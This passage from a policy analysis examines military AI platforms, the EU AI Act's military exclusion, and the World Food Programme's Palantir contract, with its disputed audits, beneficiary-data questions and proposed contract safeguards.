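Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this focus with the political challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. The commercial motive does not make the claim false, and software that shows hospitals and shelters during target selection would be useful. But warnings protect people only if officers act on them, and officials reportedly bypassed a targeting platform's warnings before the strike on the school in Minab.

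No public figures show whether the centre in Kiryat Gat has reduced attacks on convoys. CENTCOM could help settle this by publishing how many notified movements came under fire before and after it opened, and the total number of movements.

### The case against it

Critics object mainly that the arrangement damages trust. One diplomat who attended meetings at the centre told Drop Site News that "the distinction between death by drone and delivery of aid is being evaporated". Patel and Bennett cite a surgeon who had worked in Gaza and testified to the British parliament that patients, some of them children, had told him drones shot them as they lay injured after an air strike. Patel and Bennett ask how survivors could tell whether the next drone had come to assess the damage or to shoot them.

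People in Gaza also have recent reasons to fear aid run with military help. In 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, backed by Israel and the United States, distributed food at sites guarded by armed American contractors. Stars and Stripes reports that Israeli troops shot hundreds of civilians around those sites. Drop Site News reports that more than 2,600 people were killed while seeking food at or near aid distribution sites during the foundation's four and a half months of work. It also reports that the coordination centre occupies the foundation's former headquarters. Families who know this history may avoid a distribution point that drones are filming, however the operators use the video.

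Agencies could also lose access if they share delivery records. If Hamas sees the records as intelligence for its enemy, it may stop convoys or detain drivers. Agencies that refuse to supply the data also risk losing access, because the centre may favour those that cooperate. Jan Egeland, who leads the Norwegian Refugee Council, welcomed American involvement as a way to get more aid in. But he said European countries "can in no way take part" in a plan that others would see as a strategic tool for Israel. The proposal was to build guarded communities in the Israeli-controlled part of Gaza, where vetted Palestinians would receive aid. Records of who receives food could be used for that vetting, which would be reuse of aid data even if no strike followed.

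Patel and Bennett add that agencies can become dependent on a supplier. The Oslo Guidelines, which set out how relief agencies should use military help in disasters, already warn UN agencies against relying on military resources, and Patel and Bennett extend the warning to data platforms. They want suppliers to disclose their military work before an agency signs a contract. They also want contracts to ban security uses of aid data, limit how long the supplier keeps the data and allow independent audits. They say agencies should be able to move their data to another system if they leave.

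These terms would work best where the agency chooses the supplier. At Kiryat Gat the US military chose it, so an agency that objects can only withhold its data and accept the effect on its convoys. A better design would give targeting staff a map of places and routes to avoid, and keep delivery quantities, contacts and past movements on a separate system run by civilians. The drone crew would still know that three cars belonged to a charity, but it could not search months of records for suspicious depots.

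### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act does not settle the matter either. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that governments or companies place on the market, put into service or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, part of the preamble that helps courts to interpret the Act, explains how this works when the purposes are mixed:

- If someone uses a military system for humanitarian or other civilian purposes, even temporarily, that use falls under the Act. Whoever uses it that way should make sure that it complies.
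- If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the company should make sure that it complies. Armed forces may still use it for military purposes outside the Act.
- If an army uses a civilian system for military purposes, that use is outside the Act.

The rule may soon matter in Poland, which signed a contract worth about $300 million in November 2026 for five years' access to Maven. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) describes Maven's purpose there as military decision-making, which the Act excludes. If Polish soldiers later used Maven to send boats to flooded villages, the Act would cover that use, and the defence ministry should then check that the system complied. The Act would still not apply when soldiers used Maven to aim artillery.

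The Act may not require much of the tools it covers. Its strictest duties apply mainly to uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and setting priorities for sending out emergency services. A tool that ranked flooded villages for rescue might qualify as high-risk, but a map of closed roads or aid trucks probably would not.

The Act is also limited geographically, applying mainly to systems on the EU market, users based in the EU and systems whose output is used there. CENTCOM's use of an American platform in Israel to track trucks in Gaza meets none of these conditions. The Act might cover an EU-based aid organisation that ran its own AI system for Gaza.

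The largest gap would remain even if the centre were in Warsaw. An aid agency could record its deliveries in a fully compliant system, and an army could then copy the records into a target file. The Act regulates AI systems but not every later use of their data, and Article 2(3) excludes the army's targeting software. Data protection law would help only if the records identified people. To protect a list of depots and truck routes, the agency would have to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier.

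## The World Food Programme's contract with Palantir

The World Food Programme (WFP), the world's largest humanitarian organisation, runs most of its supply chain on software from Palantir, which also supplies Maven and other military systems. WFP relies on its contract to keep its data from Palantir's other customers. WFP has not made the contract public.

### From a pilot to a five-year renewal

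WFP and Palantir began a pilot project in 2017. On 5 February 2019 they announced a five-year partnership reportedly worth $45 million, according to Common Dreams' *Breathtaking and Terrifying* (2019).

That sum was apparently the value of Palantir's donated work, not a price WFP paid. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter to WFP from civil society groups, calls the agreement "pro bono". The letter also cites UN procurement data showing that WFP contracted Palantir for $2.5 million of related support between 2017 and 2024. The donation gave WFP a capable system at little cost, but it may have left the agency with little reason to compare suppliers.

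Critics objected within days. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re: Palantir Agreement* (2019) asked WFP to publish the terms, explain how it had chosen Palantir and set up an independent review panel. The partnership went ahead. In *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, Aaron Martin and Quito Tsui, two researchers on humanitarian technology, take this as a sign that objections from the public and the aid sector cannot stop such arrangements.

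A five-year term starting in February 2019 would have ended in early 2024, so an extension presumably covered the period until the latest renewal. Accounts agree that the renewal is for five years but differ on its date. The open letter, written in September 2026, dates it to July. But on 10 August the trade site Biometric Update described WFP as preparing to renew (Kimery, 2026, *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*). A day later, Tech for Bad's petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026) cited a report by France 24 and PassBlue that the parties would sign that month. In October, the Global Digital Justice Forum's page introducing the letter first said that WFP had renewed the partnership, but further down said it had "reportedly" done so.

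According to the same page, WFP is preparing to lead supply chain reforms across the UN, so other agencies' data could end up on the platform too.

### What the system does for WFP

WFP built its platform, DOTS, on Palantir's Foundry. DOTS combines data from WFP's separate systems. According to the Global Digital Justice Forum, the data cover what food WFP moves, its origin and route, obstacles on the way, who transports it, which partners distribute it, and who receives it and where. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* (2026), summarising research by the campaign Tech for Bad, says that DOTS holds only aggregate data on recipients.

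The pilot combined data on the nutritional value, origin, delivery time and cost of food. Suppose WFP has to send 100 tonnes of lentils to Velm. One supplier charges $600 a tonne and delivers in 20 days, and another charges $550 and takes 60. The slower supplier would deliver too late if the planner learned of the shortage with only 30 days of food left. If the system shows the shortage 70 days ahead, the planner can take the cheaper offer and save $5,000.

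WFP said in 2019 that the pilot had already saved it $30 million, according to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*. WFP argued in its announcement that small efficiencies mattered because it was buying 3 million tonnes of food and delivering 15 billion rations a year. If a daily ration costs 50 cents, $30 million pays for 60 million rations, which is 0.4% of a year's deliveries but enough to feed about 164,000 people for a year. Savings matter more now because WFP's budget has since shrunk.

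WFP also says that DOTS helps staff find information quickly and anticipate problems. On a page about its work during the COVID-19 pandemic, it credits the partnership with an "instrumental role" in delivering more aid to more people. Higher funding in those years probably explains part of the increase. The savings are WFP's own figure, and they support having such a system more than they support buying it from Palantir. To judge the supplier, WFP would have to compare DOTS with what another company's software or its own could do for the same operations.

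### What the internal reviews reportedly found

Two internal reviews are central to the critics' case, and both became public through second-hand accounts. According to the Global Digital Justice Forum, a 2020 legal audit reportedly drew attention to contract language that allowed Palantir to "utilise data for performance improvement".

The phrase could mean something harmless, such as recording how long a search takes so that engineers can make it faster. It could also let Palantir train a model on WFP's truck journeys. Such a model might learn how much rain slows a lorry on an unpaved road, and Palantir could build it into a product for an army, which would then benefit from WFP's data without receiving any delivery records. Responsible Data anticipated this in 2019, when it asked WFP to limit Palantir's ability to apply models and analyses built from WFP's data to other datasets. Nothing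 public shows that Palantir has used WFP's data in this way, or whether the phrase is still in the renewed contract.

The second review is an August 2025 audit by WFP's Office of the Inspector General. The journalist Jessica Le Masurier reported on the leaked audit for France 24 and PassBlue on 7 August 2026. The open letter quotes the auditors' finding that key privacy concerns about DOTS "have not been adequately addressed" since the partnership began. The auditors rated the failures in privacy and risk management "high priority" and found no "clearly defined exit strategy".

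WFP's published documents are milder. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) found no weaknesses in 2025 that would seriously compromise the agency's objectives. It lists an audit of "Data Platforms and Governance" rated "some improvement needed", the second-best of four ratings. This may be the leaked audit, since the subject and year match, but nothing confirms it. Both descriptions could be accurate, because WFP's auditors prioritise individual findings separately from the overall rating.

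Other WFP documents make the leaked findings more plausible. In its data strategy for 2024–2026, the agency rated its data maturity at the second of five levels and said its data governance needed strengthening. An August 2023 WFP audit of how partner organisations process data included an observation on privacy impact assessments. A WFP evaluation called for a clear position on the responsible use of digital technology.

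Since 2021, WFP's disclosure policy has required it to publish internal audits, with some exceptions. If the August 2025 audit fell under an exception, WFP could at least say which one and publish a redacted version.

### Whether recipients' data pass through DOTS

WFP says the software handles no data on the people the agency feeds. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, told a session of the UN Committee on World Food Security that the software processed "no beneficiary data, no personal identifying information". Management repeated this in a letter to all staff.

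Critics point to WFP's own reporting. Tech for Bad found that WFP listed DOTS among the "key digital applications" in the ecosystem around SCOPE, its system for managing recipients' identities, and that DOTS was used there for "data reconciliation". SCOPE held 63.8 million identities in 2021, and WFP was actively managing about 20 million of them, according to Goldberg and Loy in *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack*.

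Both sides could be right, depending on how WFP reconciles the data. Suppose DOTS records that 42 tonnes of food went to Velm for a week, and SCOPE records that 11,400 people collected 3.5 kg each, or 39.9 tonnes. Staff can detect the 2.1-tonne gap by comparing the two totals, without any names leaving SCOPE. To find out whether somebody collected twice, they would need individual records. If WFP compares only totals, Bauer's statement about personal information would be correct, although a total of 11,400 recipients is still information about beneficiaries.

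WFP could settle most of the dispute by publishing a list of the data fields that pass between SCOPE and DOTS, which would reveal nothing about any recipient.

The theft of Gaza registration data in May 2026 does not help settle it. WFP said that the intruders reached a separate application used only in Palestine and that the breach did not affect SCOPE or its other systems. It also denied any connection with Palantir's software.

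### What an army could learn from food deliveries

Supply data can be sensitive even if WFP is right about names. Velm's north district has 12,000 people, who need six tonnes of food a day. Suppose the system shows 42 tonnes in the district's stores and six trucks a day bringing one tonne each, five of them over the same bridge. An army that wanted to force the residents out could see that closing the bridge would cut deliveries to one tonne a day and empty the stores in a little over eight days. Starving civilians is unlawful, but the records would make it easier to plan.

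Reports of obstacles are also useful to armies. If drivers report that soldiers turned them back at the same crossroads on Monday and Tuesday, the other side can infer a checkpoint there. A sudden order of rations for 3,000 people in a village of 500 suggests that about 2,500 displaced people have arrived. Transport records may also contain personal data, because a haulier with a single truck is an identifiable person.

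The Global Digital Justice Forum warns that this kind of information could help someone control or restrict civilians' access to food. It says there is "currently no proof that this has occurred", and argues that WFP's secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out. Because secrecy is not evidence of misuse, the grade for reuse in targeting remains "possible", and reuse for cutting off food gets the same grade.

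According to Goldberg and Loy, the digital rights group Access Now says that aid agencies risk losing their protection under international law by working with technology companies linked to armed forces. The treaty rules don't support this as a general claim, because a depot's protection doesn't depend on who wrote its inventory software. The more immediate danger for WFP's drivers is that fighters will stop accepting their presence.

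### Contract terms as controls

The open letter's signatories want WFP to withdraw from the contract, commission an independent public review and move away from Palantir on a fixed timetable. Patel and Bennett's proposals, described earlier, would instead tighten the terms of such contracts. The table shows how each term would work if WFP adopted it.

| Term | What it would stop | Who could enforce it | How anyone would notice a breach |
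|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the supplier's military business | WFP signing without knowing about the supplier's other customers | WFP's procurement staff, mainly before signing | Journalists or public contract records; secret work could stay hidden |
| Ban on reuse | The supplier using aid data for other customers | WFP, probably through private arbitration | Access logs, a whistleblower or data turning up elsewhere |
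| Retention limit | Searches through years of past movements | WFP | An auditor finding old records or backups |
| Audit rights | Breaches of the other terms that rely on nobody looking | WFP's inspector general or an outside auditor | The supplier refusing access or records |
| Exit plan | WFP being unable to leave after a breach | WFP's management and Executive Board | A failed rehearsal, or a failed attempt to leave |

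People whose data is covered by the contract cannot enforce any of these terms, because they are not parties to it and WFP is immune from suit in most national courts. They have to rely on the governments on WFP's Executive Board.

Disclosure of Palantir's intelligence ties would have changed little in 2019, when press reports already described it as a company with CIA funding. Disclosure could matter more during a contract, since Palantir's partnership with the Israeli military, for example, came almost five years after its deal with WFP. A useful clause would require the supplier to report new military or intelligence ties and let WFP leave without penalty when one occurs.

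A ban on reuse has to cover models and statistics as well as records, or the supplier could keep what its software had learned from the records. WFP would need logs to detect a breach. If an engineer exports three months of truck stops, the log should show who did it and why, and WFP should immediately receive its own copy that the supplier cannot edit. Palantir (2026) said in a letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, that it gives its platforms strong privacy and data governance controls whether or not the law requires them. But the customer has to configure and check them, and the leaked audit reportedly found WFP's management of privacy risks deficient.

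Palantir's contracts with armed forces could include a similar clause. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* recommends that the company define permitted and forbidden uses in its work for the US government. A military contract could forbid the customer from loading aid data into targeting software, but Palantir would then have to enforce that ban against a far larger customer than WFP.

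A contract cannot stop a US court or agency from issuing a legal demand to an American company. WFP could argue that UN immunity protects its files even on a supplier's servers, but only if it learns of the demand. The contract should therefore require Palantir to contest demands for WFP's data and to notify WFP of them whenever the law allows.

Of these terms, only retention limits reduce the amount of data that anybody could misuse. A depot with one delivery a week leaves 104 records in two years, enough to reveal its routine, but only about four in 30 days. But planners need older data, for example to predict when the rains will close a road. WFP could keep monthly totals for each district and delete the records of individual trucks, though it would also have to delete them from backups and other copies.

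Audit rights are of little use if WFP lacks the staff to exercise them. WFP's Inspector General already uses audit clauses to examine contractors, and issued two reports in 2025 that were not in the annual plan. But an 8.6% budget cut that year froze 11 of the office's posts. The office now expects to audit high-risk parts of WFP about every 3.1 years and moderate-risk parts every 7.9 years. At those rates, a five-year contract would get one or two audits if WFP classed DOTS as high-risk, and might get none if it classed DOTS as moderate-risk. Yearly audits by an outside firm, at the supplier's expense, would close that gap if WFP chose the firm and received its report directly.

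Without an exit plan, WFP cannot credibly threaten to enforce the other terms, because even after a serious breach, switching off DOTS could delay food for millions of people, and Palantir would know that. A plan would specify the format in which WFP would get its data back, how long the old and new systems would run side by side, and which staff could operate the replacement without Palantir's engineers.

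Other customers' experience suggests that leaving Palantir can be difficult. In June 2026 the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the French company ChapsVision would take over Palantir's contract with France's domestic intelligence agency. The same day, Palantir denied that its agreement was ending, according to Intelligence Online's *Palantir contre Lecornu* (2026). In England, Coventry City Council wrote annual decision points into its Palantir contract. After a review of cost, governance, its AI policy and public confidence, the council renewed the contract for £750,000 despite criticism of the rising price (Computing's *Coventry Council renews Palantir AI deal despite mounting criticism*).

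Annual decision points would still be better than a five-year commitment with no break, if that is what WFP has signed. At each one, WFP could rehearse leaving by having one country office export its data and plan a month of deliveries without DOTS. WFP would learn whether it could leave and still deliver food on time and, if not, what to fix before the next review.
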